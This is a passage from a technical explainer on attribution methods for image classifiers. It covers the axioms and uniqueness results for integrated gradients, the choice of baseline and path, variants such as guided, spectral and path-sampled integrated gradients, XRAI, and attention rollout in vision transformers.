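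Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′) and using more steps if they don't match. The check takes little computation, but errors of opposite sign on different pixels can cancel, so a correct total doesn't guarantee that each pixel's score is correct. In the example here, both scores are too large by the same factor, so a map with a rescaled colour range would look right even at 4 steps.

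### The axioms and the methods that break them

Completeness is one of several axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues use to compare attribution methods. They start with sensitivity (a), which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients violate this axiom in the saturated network, where x gets zero attribution.

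Deconvolution and guided backpropagation break it too, for a different reason. Consider

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. The signal reaching ReLU(x₂) in the backward pass is negative, and both methods discard negative signals, so x₂ gets an attribution of zero, where an ordinary gradient would be −1.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input also get the same attributions. Gradients satisfy it because a derivative depends only on the function, and integrated gradients inherits this. Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't, and neither does DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline and passes contributions backwards in proportion to the differences. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this by comparing F with a second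 network:

G(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks always agree because the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal when x₁ is at least 1, and neither can be positive when x₁ is smaller. For an input of (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT assigns the same values in F, but 2 and −1 in G. Both pairs add up to 1, so checking completeness doesn't reveal the discrepancy.

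Whether this counts against DeepLIFT depends on what the reader wants to know. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training could end at either set of parameters by chance, and that attributions shouldn't depend on which one it reaches. This is persuasive if the question is which pixels affect the label, but someone asking how this particular network computes the label might want different explanations for the two networks.

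Sensitivity (b), which other papers call the dummy axiom, requires an attribution of zero for any variable that the function doesn't depend on. Linearity requires that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks, aF₁ + bF₂, be the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. For example, if a system averages the outputs of two classifiers, its map should be the average of their maps. Saliency maps with absolute values break linearity. If F₂ = −F₁, the sum of the networks is zero and its map is blank, but the separate maps are both positive and can't cancel. Taking absolute values of integrated gradients also breaks linearity, as well as completeness.

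Two variables are symmetric if swapping them never changes the function's output. Symmetry preservation requires that symmetric variables get equal attributions when they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For example, x₁ and x₂ must get equal attributions in sigmoid(x₁ + x₂) if both are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input.

Sundararajan and colleagues also state that completeness implies sensitivity (a). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) correct this slightly in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. A complete method could attribute the entire change in the classifier's output to a pixel that didn't change. Integrated gradients can't, because x_i − x′_i is zero for such a pixel, so the implication holds for this method.

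### Comparison with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the payoff of a joint project among its participants. For an image, the procedure starts from the baseline and switches the features one at a time to their values in the photograph, recording how much the output changes each time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is switched, taken over all possible orders.

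For x₁x₂², if x₁ changes from 0 to 1 first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes too, so x₂ gets the full 1. If x₂ changes first, x₁ gets it. Averaging the two orders gives each input 1/2, whereas integrated gradients gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. The Shapley calculation only uses the outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where x₂² equals x₂, so the exponent doesn't affect the result.

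Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that this pattern is general. When F is a product of powers of the distances from the baseline, integrated gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents, while Shapley values divide it equally among the variables in the product. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101. They consider this equitable and the equal split naive, but that judgment depends on the values between the baseline and the input being meaningful. If x₁ can only be 0 or 1, then x₁¹⁰⁰ and x₁ are the same feature, and the uneven split comes entirely from inputs that never occur.

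Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller variable, so integrated gradients attributes the full change of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. Shapley values give 1/2 to each, since the output stays at 0 until both variables have changed from their baseline values to their input values. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other. One argument for integrated gradients is that slightly increasing x₁ would raise the output, while slightly increasing x₂ wouldn't. But the output would be 0 without x₂, which favours Shapley values.

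Integrated gradients can also be unstable on the same function. It gives all the credit to x₁ if the input is (1, 1.01) and to x₂ if the input is (1.01, 1), even though the change would be invisible in an image. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such instability is possible in networks with ReLUs or max operations, where the attributions may fail to be Lipschitz continuous in the input. If the network's gradient is Lipschitz continuous, the attributions are too.

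Integrated gradients takes far less computation than averaging over every order in which features can be switched from the baseline to the photograph. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features even if each pixel counts as one, so there are 10,000 factorial possible orders. Sampling a few orders doesn't help much, because each takes 10,000 evaluations of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that the intermediate images, which mix pixels from the photograph and the baseline, differ so much from the training data that they distort the result. With a black baseline, integrated gradients uses uniformly darkened photographs instead, which look more natural but can also be unlike the training data.

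### Path methods and cost sharing

A straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the photograph. Let γ(t) be any path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The corresponding path method gives feature i the attribution

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂x_i × γ_i′(t) dt

The same completeness proof applies to every path, so the attributions always have the same total, but how that total is divided depends on the path. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with F = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the path is drawn in a unit square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, x₁ gets the area below the path and x₂ gets the area above it. The diagonal gives each of them 1/2. A path along the bottom edge and then up the right side has no area below it, so x₂ gets the full attribution of 1. A path up the left side and then along the top edge gives the full attribution to x₁.

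These two edge paths correspond to the two orders in the Shapley calculation. With n features there are n! such paths, and the Shapley value averages over all of them. Integrated gradients uses one path and changes every feature at the same time.

Economists studied the same formulas before anyone applied them to neural networks. In a cost-sharing problem, each participant i demands an amount x_i of a service, F(x) is the total cost, and the aim is to divide the bill fairly. In the solution named after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, all demands grow from zero to their final values in the same proportion, and each participant pays the average marginal cost of their own demand along the way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the Aumann-Shapley formula for a general reference point. This is exactly the formula for integrated gradients, with pixels in place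 of participants and the classifier's output in place of the cost. Cost sharing naturally starts from zero demand, but someone has to choose the starting point for an image.

### The uniqueness claims of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues used this connection to argue that integrated gradients has a special status among attribution methods. They claimed that any method with implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness must be a path method, citing a theorem that Eric Friedman proved for cost sharing in 2004. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged an exception for methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley values, which also satisfy all of these axioms.

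Lundstrom and colleagues showed that Friedman's theorem doesn't transfer to classifiers. It assumes that cost never falls when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative, but a classifier's output can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and its attributions can be negative. Without those assumptions, the axioms allow paths that take detours. For F = x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), they use a path that runs through (0, 1) and (1, 1) before it reaches (1, 0). This method satisfies all four axioms, yet it gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of −1, although x₂ is 0 in both the input and the baseline.

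Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, and averages of such paths. On a function that never decreases, these can't produce a negative attribution, so the detour method lies outside the family. The formal definition of "path methods" from 2017 doesn't exclude detours, so the term could include them, but Friedman's theorem doesn't cover that wider claim. Lundstrom and colleagues left a version of the wider claim, with a limit on path length, as an open conjecture.

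The symmetry claim fails for a simpler reason. Symmetry preservation only applies to features that have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas prove that a path must keep two such features equal all the way, but the axiom says nothing about features with different values, so the path is free to bend there. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a compact example for values between 0 and 1:

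γ_i(t) = x′_i + (x_i − x′_i) t^((x_i − x′_i)²)

Two features that cover the same distance have the same exponent, so they move together and the path preserves symmetry. For F = x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0.5), the exponents are 1 and 0.25, so x₁ rises steadily and x₂ rises early. The attributions are 0.4 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, whereas the straight line gives 0.25 each.

Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and don't consider it a reason to abandon straight-line paths. But *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a method people use in practice, whose path adapts to the classifier, and proves that it also preserves symmetry. Symmetry therefore gives no basis for choosing between this method and straight-line integrated gradients.

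### The axioms that do single it out

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim about path methods by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative attribution if the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline towards its input value. For continuously differentiable functions, the methods that satisfy linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b) and this axiom are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. They extend the result to ReLU networks wherever the attributions exist. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both belong to this family, so singling out either one requires further axioms.

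Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four results that do so:

| Methods considered | Axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Methods with a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Smooth and ReLU networks |
| All attribution methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Smooth and ReLU networks |
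| All attribution methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity | Smooth networks; ReLU networks too if one adds non-decreasing positivity |
| All attribution methods with a baseline | Division of products by exponent, continuity under Taylor approximation | Smooth networks |

"Smooth" here means analytic, so a Taylor series reproduces the function near every point. For ReLU networks, the results hold wherever the integral exists.

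Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when an input's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the network is adjusted accordingly. For a path method, this forces every path to be a stretched copy of the path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1). On that path, all features start equal and end equal, so symmetry applies to every pair and the path must be the diagonal. The original 2017 proof covered only this input and baseline, and affine scale invariance extends the conclusion to all the others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger form of symmetry in place of affine scale invariance, but it still allowed other paths.

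When the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each attribution to be proportional to the value of its input. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), where the output is 64, integrated gradients gives 16 and 48, the same one-to-three ratio as the inputs, while Shapley values give 19 and 45. Shapley values satisfy every other axiom in that row of the table, so only proportionality distinguishes the two methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom looks more sensible for investors who share a payout than for machine learning.

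Symmetric monotonicity compares attributions per unit of change. If the derivative of one function with respect to feature i is nowhere larger than the derivative of another function with respect to feature j, then the attribution of i divided by the distance i moved can't exceed the same ratio for j. The axiom also requires an attribution of zero for any feature that didn't move. It is probably the easiest of these additional axioms to accept for images, because it only requires that features with larger gradients throughout get more credit per unit of change. Shapley values violate it in the x₁x₂² example. The derivative of x₁x₂² with respect to x₁ always equals the derivative of x₂³/3 with respect to x₂, but x₁ gets an attribution of 1/2 in the first function and x₂ gets 1/3 in the second.

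The remaining result starts with products of powers and divides each product's value among its variables in proportion to their exponents. It then requires that the attributions for successively better Taylor approximations of a function approach the attributions for the function itself. This is close to assuming the answer, since the rule for products already contains the formula for integrated gradients on every polynomial.

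The correction is missing from some recent work. Sarpong and Commey still say that symmetry preservation and the other 2017 axioms single out integrated gradients within the classes of methods that the original papers consider, but without affine scale invariance, the bent paths are counterexamples. They also say that each characterisation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, which is too strong, because three of the four results in the table don't assume a path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) does fix the path first. It proves that a set of axioms then forces the path formula, and concludes that the remaining question is which path to choose.

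Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method. In cost sharing, no method can satisfy every desirable property, and they think the same may be true of attribution. They regard the less common axioms as describing when integrated gradients is preferable.

### Axioms instead of tests on images

Sundararajan and colleagues preferred axioms because two common tests have weaknesses. One alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score drops. The altered image may look unlike anything in the training data, which can lower the score even if the classifier never relied on those pixels. The other measures how much of the attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object, which tests localisation rather than faithfulness.

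Axioms avoid both problems, but they can only rule out certain faults in the attribution method, which is all Sundararajan and colleagues claim. The axioms can't show that a map of a particular photograph is useful, or that the sum used enough steps. Sundararajan and colleagues also note that integrated gradients doesn't describe how features interact or what logic the network follows.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's evidence from photographs is qualitative. They applied integrated gradients to GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with a black baseline and the highest-scoring class as the target. They showed the results for a handful of images next to gradient times input, and judged that integrated gradients better reflected the distinctive features of each image. They pointed to a fireboat as an example where the gradients highlighted irrelevant features. They reported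 no measurements or independent viewers' ratings for this comparison.

The comparison is harder to judge because Sundararajan and colleagues displayed the attributions multiplied by the photograph's pixels. With a black baseline, each attribution already contains the pixel's brightness as a factor, so the displayed image includes that factor twice. Some of the detail in these maps may therefore come from the photograph itself.

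## Choosing the baseline and the path for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient along the path by x_i − x′_i, so any pixel that has the same value in the photograph and the baseline gets a score of zero, however much the classifier relies on that pixel.

Take a detector for dark pixels, f(x) = w(1 − x), where 0 is black, 1 is white and w is positive. For a black pixel, the output is w, the highest possible value. The gradient is −w everywhere, so the attribution is

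(0 − 0) × (−w) = 0 with a black baseline

(0 − 1) × (−w) = w with a white baseline

Both results satisfy completeness. Going from black to black changes nothing, while going from white to black raises the output from 0 to w.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the classifier's score at the baseline is close to zero. This check would rule out black here, because f(0) = w, but it isn't always enough. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)x₂ is high when a dark object pixel x₁ lies next to a bright background pixel x₂. The output is 0 for both all-black and all-white images, and 1 for the input (0, 1). With a black baseline, the background gets the full score of 1 because only x₂ differs from the input, while a white baseline gives that score to the object because only x₁ differs.

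*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi et al., 2019) shows the same effect in a photograph of a black beetle. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns attribution to the bright background but none to the centre of the beetle.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, point out that this blindness to the baseline colour follows from the baseline's purpose, which is to represent missing features that a map should not highlight. But a black baseline treats black pixels as missing, even when they belong to real objects. They compare this to a medical model that uses a blood sugar level of zero to represent a missing value, although a real reading of zero would be fatal.

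### The input-shift experiment

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, showed that the baseline can also change meaning without anyone noticing. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black, with black stored as 0 and white as 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0. The second network has the same weights, and only the constants in its first layer differ. With m for the shift, they set

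b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm, so that wᵀ(x + m) + b₂ = wᵀx + b₁

The two networks therefore give the same output and the same gradient for every digit, and both classify 98.3% of them correctly.

Plain gradients gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros did not. When Kindermans and colleagues used a black image as the baseline, with every pixel set to the lowest value in the dataset, the integrated gradients maps matched.

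With a single pixel as input, if the first network computes 3x, the second computes 3(x + 1). With a baseline of zero, a white pixel gets a score of 3 in the first network and 0 in the second, while a black pixel gets 0 in the first and −3 in the second. The scores move from the digit to the background because zero represents black in the first network and white in the second.

The experiment shows that a baseline should be specified as an image, not a number, and that a map is hard to interpret without knowing how the images were preprocessed. One of the mismatched maps compares the digit with a black image and the other with a white one, and the attributions in each add up to the correct difference in output. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either map contains an error, or that black is the right baseline.

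Kindermans and colleagues also found shifts that distort the maps even with a black baseline. When they added a fixed checkerboard to every digit, it appeared in the maps for both baselines. With a suitably constructed shift, the map for a digit showed a hand-drawn cat. Adding the same pattern to the baseline would restore the original map, since x − x′ would be unchanged, but only someone who knew about the pattern could do this. Someone inspecting a heatmap would notice a cat, but could mistake a less recognisable distortion for an explanation.

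### Blurred, random and averaged baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to contain no signal. A slightly altered picture of a microscope might score zero for "elephant", but using it as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the map. They consider random noise as valid a baseline as a black image, though they think black may show edges more cleanly. Sturmfels and colleagues compared several other baselines, and Sarpong and Commey list the average of the data as another common choice.

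| Baseline | Question the map answers | Weakness | Gradient calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | What do the brighter pixels add to a dark image? | Ignores black pixels | 20 to 300 |
| Mean image | What distinguishes this photograph from the average one? | Ignores pixels of average colour | 20 to 300 |
| Blurred photograph | What does the fine detail add? | Favours edges over smooth areas | 20 to 300 |
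| Uniform noise | What does the photograph add to random pixels? | Ignores pixels that match by chance | 20 to 300 per noise image |
| Training images | Why does this photograph score differently from typical ones? | Needs many samples | One per sample, often 100 to 500 |

The range of 20 to 300 is Sundararajan and colleagues' recommendation for a single baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 calls.

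Another option is the maximum-distance baseline, which sets every pixel to the allowed value farthest from its own. Every pixel then differs from its baseline value, but the baseline is a crude negative of the photograph, so it hardly represents missing information.

Another option is to average the maps from several baselines. Kapishnikov and colleagues use one black and one white baseline, which doubles the number of gradient calls. They argue that every pixel then has an equal chance of contributing, because its distances to black and white always add up to 1. However, this holds for absolute distances, and attributions use signed ones. A mid-grey pixel is 0.5 above black and 0.5 below white, so its two contributions cancel if its average gradient is the same on both paths. Averaging the black and white maps gives a different result from using a single mid-grey baseline only if the classifier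 is nonlinear, because in a linear classifier averaging over any set of baselines gives the same map as using their mean.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average over the training data. Their method, expected gradients, is

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i]

where x′ is a random training image and α a random number between 0 and 1. Each sample requires drawing an image and an α, blending the image with the photograph, computing one gradient, and multiplying it by the difference. Averaging the samples approximates both the integral along the path and the average over baselines. The attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output over the training images, so completeness holds in a modified form. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the other axioms for a single baseline have similar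 counterparts.

Erion and colleagues designed expected gradients for use during training, where they penalise networks whose attributions have unwanted properties. One sample per image was enough there, because the errors average out over many training steps. A map for a single photograph needs far more samples, and Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients converges more slowly than integrated gradients as samples are added. In Erion and colleagues' benchmark, which used synthetic data with correlated features rather than photographs, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures, mostly by small margins such as 3.73 to 3.67. For images, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

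A random baseline can also be the photograph plus Gaussian noise, which makes expected gradients resemble SmoothGrad. The main difference is that SmoothGrad with gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the noisy pixel, while expected gradients multiplies it by the noise alone. In a linear classifier, the gradient is constant and the noise averages to zero, so the expected gradients map also averages to zero, even if the classifier depends heavily on the pixels.

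No baseline has consistently performed best in tests on images. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how far the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most alternatives, and the blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. A baseline can therefore do better in a test that removes pixels in a similar way.

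*Guided Integrated Gradients* instead measured agreement with regions that people had marked. For ordinary integrated gradients on ImageNet photographs, the score was 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 with black and white, and 0.689 with two random images. On retinal scans, the order reversed, with scores of 0.833 for black, 0.824 for black and white, and 0.791 for two random images.

### Noise on the straight path

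The images on the path from the baseline to the input can be unlike the training data. A black baseline gives darkened photographs, and a training image used as the baseline gives blends that look like double exposures. The gradients at these images may have little to do with how the classifier treats ordinary photographs.

Sturmfels and colleagues found that the output for the correct class rises steeply near the baseline and then levels off. *Guided Integrated Gradients* shows a case where the output hardly changes from α = 0.3 onwards, but the gradients remain large. The change in output sums the contributions of all pixels, and large contributions can cancel. If two pixels have gradients of 5 and −5 and both get brighter by the same amount, the output stays the same while one pixel accumulates a positive score and the other a negative one. The gradients at different points on the path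 are also correlated, so these scores don't average out. Taking more steps doesn't remove this noise, because it is part of the exact integral.

### Guided Integrated Gradients

Guided Integrated Gradients tries to avoid large gradients by choosing the path as it goes. It starts at the baseline and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient for every pixel that hasn't yet reached its value in the photograph.
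2. Select the 10% of these pixels with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only the selected pixels towards their final values, and add each one's gradient times its change to its score.

The path can stray far from the straight line. Placing anchors along the line and running the procedure separately between neighbouring anchors limits this. The number of gradient calls can be the same as for a straight path, but each step depends on the previous one, so the steps for one photograph can't run in parallel.

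On ImageNet photographs with a black baseline, agreement with human-marked regions rose from 0.655 to 0.712 for an Inception network and from 0.669 to 0.711 for a ResNet. On the retinal scans, agreement started at 0.833, then fell to 0.619 without anchors and rose to 0.863 with 20. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of anchors, which has no obvious correct value. Grad-CAM scored higher than either method on the ImageNet photographs, at 0.761 for Inception.

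Another experiment used closed paths, which start and end at the same photograph. The paper argues that every pixel should get a score of zero on such a path, because each closed path has a reverse that cancels it. The guided method's squared error was about four to five times lower than integrated gradients' on two of the three networks, and 3.6 times lower on the third. This supports the claim that the guided method accumulates less noise, but it doesn't show that the remaining scores are on the right pixels.

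The guided method keeps completeness, implementation invariance, both sensitivity axioms and symmetry preservation. The paper leaves additivity, the part of linearity that requires the map for a sum of two classifiers to equal the sum of their maps, for further study. A small example shows that additivity fails because the path depends on the classifier. Let F₁ = x₁x₂ + x₁ and F₂ = x₂ − x₁, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), and suppose the method always moves the variable with the smaller absolute gradient. For F₁, x₂ moves first and the attributions are (2, 0). For F₂, they are (−1, 1) on any path, so the two maps add up to (1, 1). But for F₁ + F₂ = x₁x₂ + x₂, x₁ moves first and the attributions are (0, 2).

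### Spectral Integrated Gradients

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, choose a path that depends only on the photograph and the baseline. For each colour channel, they treat the difference x − x′ as a matrix and apply the singular value decomposition:

x − x′ = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each term is a simple pattern made from one column vector and one row vector, and its singular value σ_i measures its strength. In natural images, the strongest patterns usually contain the broad structure and the weakest contain texture and noise. The path adds the strong patterns first. Pattern i starts to appear at

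s_i = (1 − ω)(1 − σ_i/σ_1)

and reaches full strength at s_i + ω. The recommended ω is 0.4, so the strongest pattern fades in between α = 0 and 0.4, and one half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7. With ω = 1, all patterns fade in together and the path is straight again.

Kim, Lee and colleagues scored the maps by adding pixels in order of importance, removing them in the same order, and subtracting the second result from the first. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the spectral method scored 0.342, the guided method 0.251 and integrated gradients 0.159. Blur Integrated Gradients, an older method that starts from a blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it, scored 0.312 on ImageNet but outscored the spectral method on pet photographs with the same network, 0.546 to 0.521. The spectral method took 1.21 seconds per image, about 16% longer than integrated gradients. Its path is optimal in the sense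 that it preserves as much of the image difference as possible with few patterns, but Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

The method keeps completeness, implementation invariance and sensitivity (b). It also keeps linearity, because the path doesn't depend on the classifier. However, it can violate the non-decreasing positivity axiom of Lundstrom and colleagues, because the path isn't always monotone. For example, take a 2 by 2 image with values 1, 1 in the top row and 1, 0 in the bottom row, a black baseline, and patterns that arrive one after the other. The first pattern raises the pixels to 1.17, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.45, and the second corrects them, so the black pixel brightens to 0.45 and then darkens back to 0. Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that the method preserves the full axiomatic guarantees of integrated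 gradients.

Ordinary symmetry preservation fails too. If the output is the product of the two top pixels and both go from 0 to 1, the pixels are interchangeable but get attributions of 0.28 and 0.72. Kim, Lee and colleagues prove a different property, which they call geometric symmetry. If reflecting an image or rotating it by a quarter turn never changes the classifier's output, the attribution map reflects or rotates with the image.

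### Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight line but average over baselines placed along it. Starting from a point s on the line leaves out the part of the integral before s. A gradient at α therefore counts only for the baselines that lie before α. If the baselines are spread evenly, that is a fraction α of them, and the average becomes

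PSIG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ α ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

This is one weighted integral, so nobody has to sample any baselines, and it takes as many gradient calls as integrated gradients.

Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the gradients contain independent noise at every point, the variance of the scores falls to a third. They confirm this on three functions of three variables but run no tests on images. The weights also shrink the signal. If the true gradient is constant, the score halves while the standard deviation of the noise falls to 58% of its original value, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the score. Multiplying an ordinary map by 0.58 would reduce the variance just as much and keep more of the signal.

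The method can help when the informative gradients lie near the photograph, but Sturmfels and colleagues found that the large changes in output occur near the baseline. For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, path sampling gives x an attribution of 0.25, compared with 1 for integrated gradients.

Path sampling satisfies implementation invariance, linearity, sensitivity (b) and symmetry preservation, but not ordinary completeness. Its attributions sum to the output at the photograph minus the average output along the path. Sensitivity (a) can also fail, because that average can equal the output at the photograph even when the output at the baseline differs. The attributions still contain the factor x_i − x′_i, so a black pixel gets zero attribution when the baseline is black.

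### Grouping pixels into regions

XRAI does not change the path but sums the noisy pixel attributions within regions. Kapishnikov and colleagues motivate this with a simulated classifier that takes two pixels as input. Its output is 1 when both pixels have the value 127. At all other points of a grid, the output is a random value of at most 0.5, with smooth interpolation between the points. Both pixels are equally important at the peak, but integrated gradients sometimes gives one of them an attribution of zero, depending on random values far from the peak. The sum of the two attributions is stable because of completeness. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" attributions of individual pixels were also mixed, but their sum was positive over the cat and negative over the dog.

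The algorithm divides the photograph into segments of similar colour. It does this six times with different settings, so the segments overlap and the result depends less on any one division. It discards segments smaller than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels to include their edges. Then it computes integrated gradients with black and white baselines, and repeatedly adds the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area to a growing mask. It ranks the segments by the order in which it adds them.

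Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the rankings by gradually sharpening a blurred photograph, starting with the areas ranked most important, and measuring how quickly the classifier's confidence recovered. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.760, XRAI 0.749, and integrated gradients 0.575 with black and white baselines and 0.515 with black alone. On Inception, XRAI scored 0.720 and Grad-CAM 0.703. XRAI's lead was larger for agreement with object outlines, at 0.836 to 0.742. Part of that lead probably comes from XRAI's segments, which follow the edges in the photograph regardless of what the classifier uses.

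XRAI keeps implementation invariance because the segments depend only on the photograph and the pixel scores only on the classifier's function. Completeness holds for the initial pixel scores but not for the final ranking. Linearity fails because the ranking depends on which segment scores highest at each step. Sensitivity (b) also fails because a pixel that the classifier ignores takes the rank of its segment.

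## Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention rollout and attention flow combine the attention matrices of all layers of a transformer into one score per patch. Abnar and Zuidema proposed both because information from different tokens mixes from layer to layer, which makes the last layer's attention weights misleading on their own.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far attention reaches across the image in a vision transformer. In the lower layers, some heads already attended to much of the image, while others attended to nearby tokens. The distance grew with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attended to tokens from all over the image.

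### A network with three tokens

Suppose a transformer has two layers and three tokens: the class token CLS and two patches, P and Q. Its attention weights W are as follows, with exact zeros to keep the arithmetic short:

| Token being updated | Weight on CLS | Weight on P | Weight on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1, P | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 1, Q | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, CLS | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

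In layer 2, the last layer, the class token's attention weights are 0.8 for P and 0.1 for Q. But P attended only to Q in layer 1, so part of what the class token receives from P came from Q.

How large that part is depends on the residual connection, which adds a token's old content to whatever attention brings in. Abnar and Zuidema leave out the value vectors and write the effect of a layer on the tokens V as

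V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I) V_l

where I is the identity matrix. Every row of W sums to 1, so every row of W + I sums to 2. Halving the matrix restores the sum to 1:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Half of each token's new content then counts as its old content, and the other half as coming through attention. This equal split is an assumption. In a real network, both parts are vectors whose lengths vary between tokens and layers. If the attention output were only a tenth as long as the token vector it is added to, a split of 0.09 for attention and 0.91 for the old content would be closer.

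In the example, the layer-1 rows become (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for CLS, (0, 0.5, 0.5) for P and (0, 0, 1) for Q. The layer-2 row for CLS becomes (0.55, 0.4, 0.05).

### Attention rollout

Rollout treats each entry of A as the proportion of one token's content that comes from another. A path from a patch to the final class token uses one entry per layer, and multiplying these entries gives the share that travels along the path. The patch's score is the sum over all its paths, which run through CLS, P or Q in the middle:

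P: 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.31

Q: 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.36

Q now ranks above P. The remaining 0.33 belongs to the class token's own starting vector, which contains no pixel data. Matrix multiplication carries out exactly these sums, so for L layers the rollout matrix is

R = A_L A_{L−1} ⋯ A_1

The assumed split matters a great deal here. Multiplying the raw matrices W without the identity gives P 0.04 and Q 0.94.

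For ViT-B/16, the steps from the attention matrices to a heatmap are:

1. Average the 12 heads in each layer, which leaves 12 matrices of 197 by 197.
2. Halve each matrix and add half the identity matrix.
3. Multiply the results, with later layers on the left.
4. Turn the class-token row into a heatmap, as for a single attention matrix.

These steps use a single forward pass and no gradients. Dosovitskiy and colleagues made such maps in 2020 with a larger model, ViT-L/16. They briefly describe averaging the heads and multiplying the matrices, but don't mention the identity matrix. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, apply all four steps to a small vision transformer that classifies defects on silicon wafers.

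Abnar and Zuidema average the heads for simplicity. The network mixes the heads' outputs between layers, so following one head through the whole network would require further assumptions. But an average can hide a head that concentrates on a single patch. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) describes an adaptation by Gildenblat that can take the maximum or minimum over heads instead. It can also discard the lowest weights, and the Dutch study discarded 80% of them. This makes the maps look crisper, but some of the clean background comes from the choice of cutoff, as with the threshold in Rectified Gradient.

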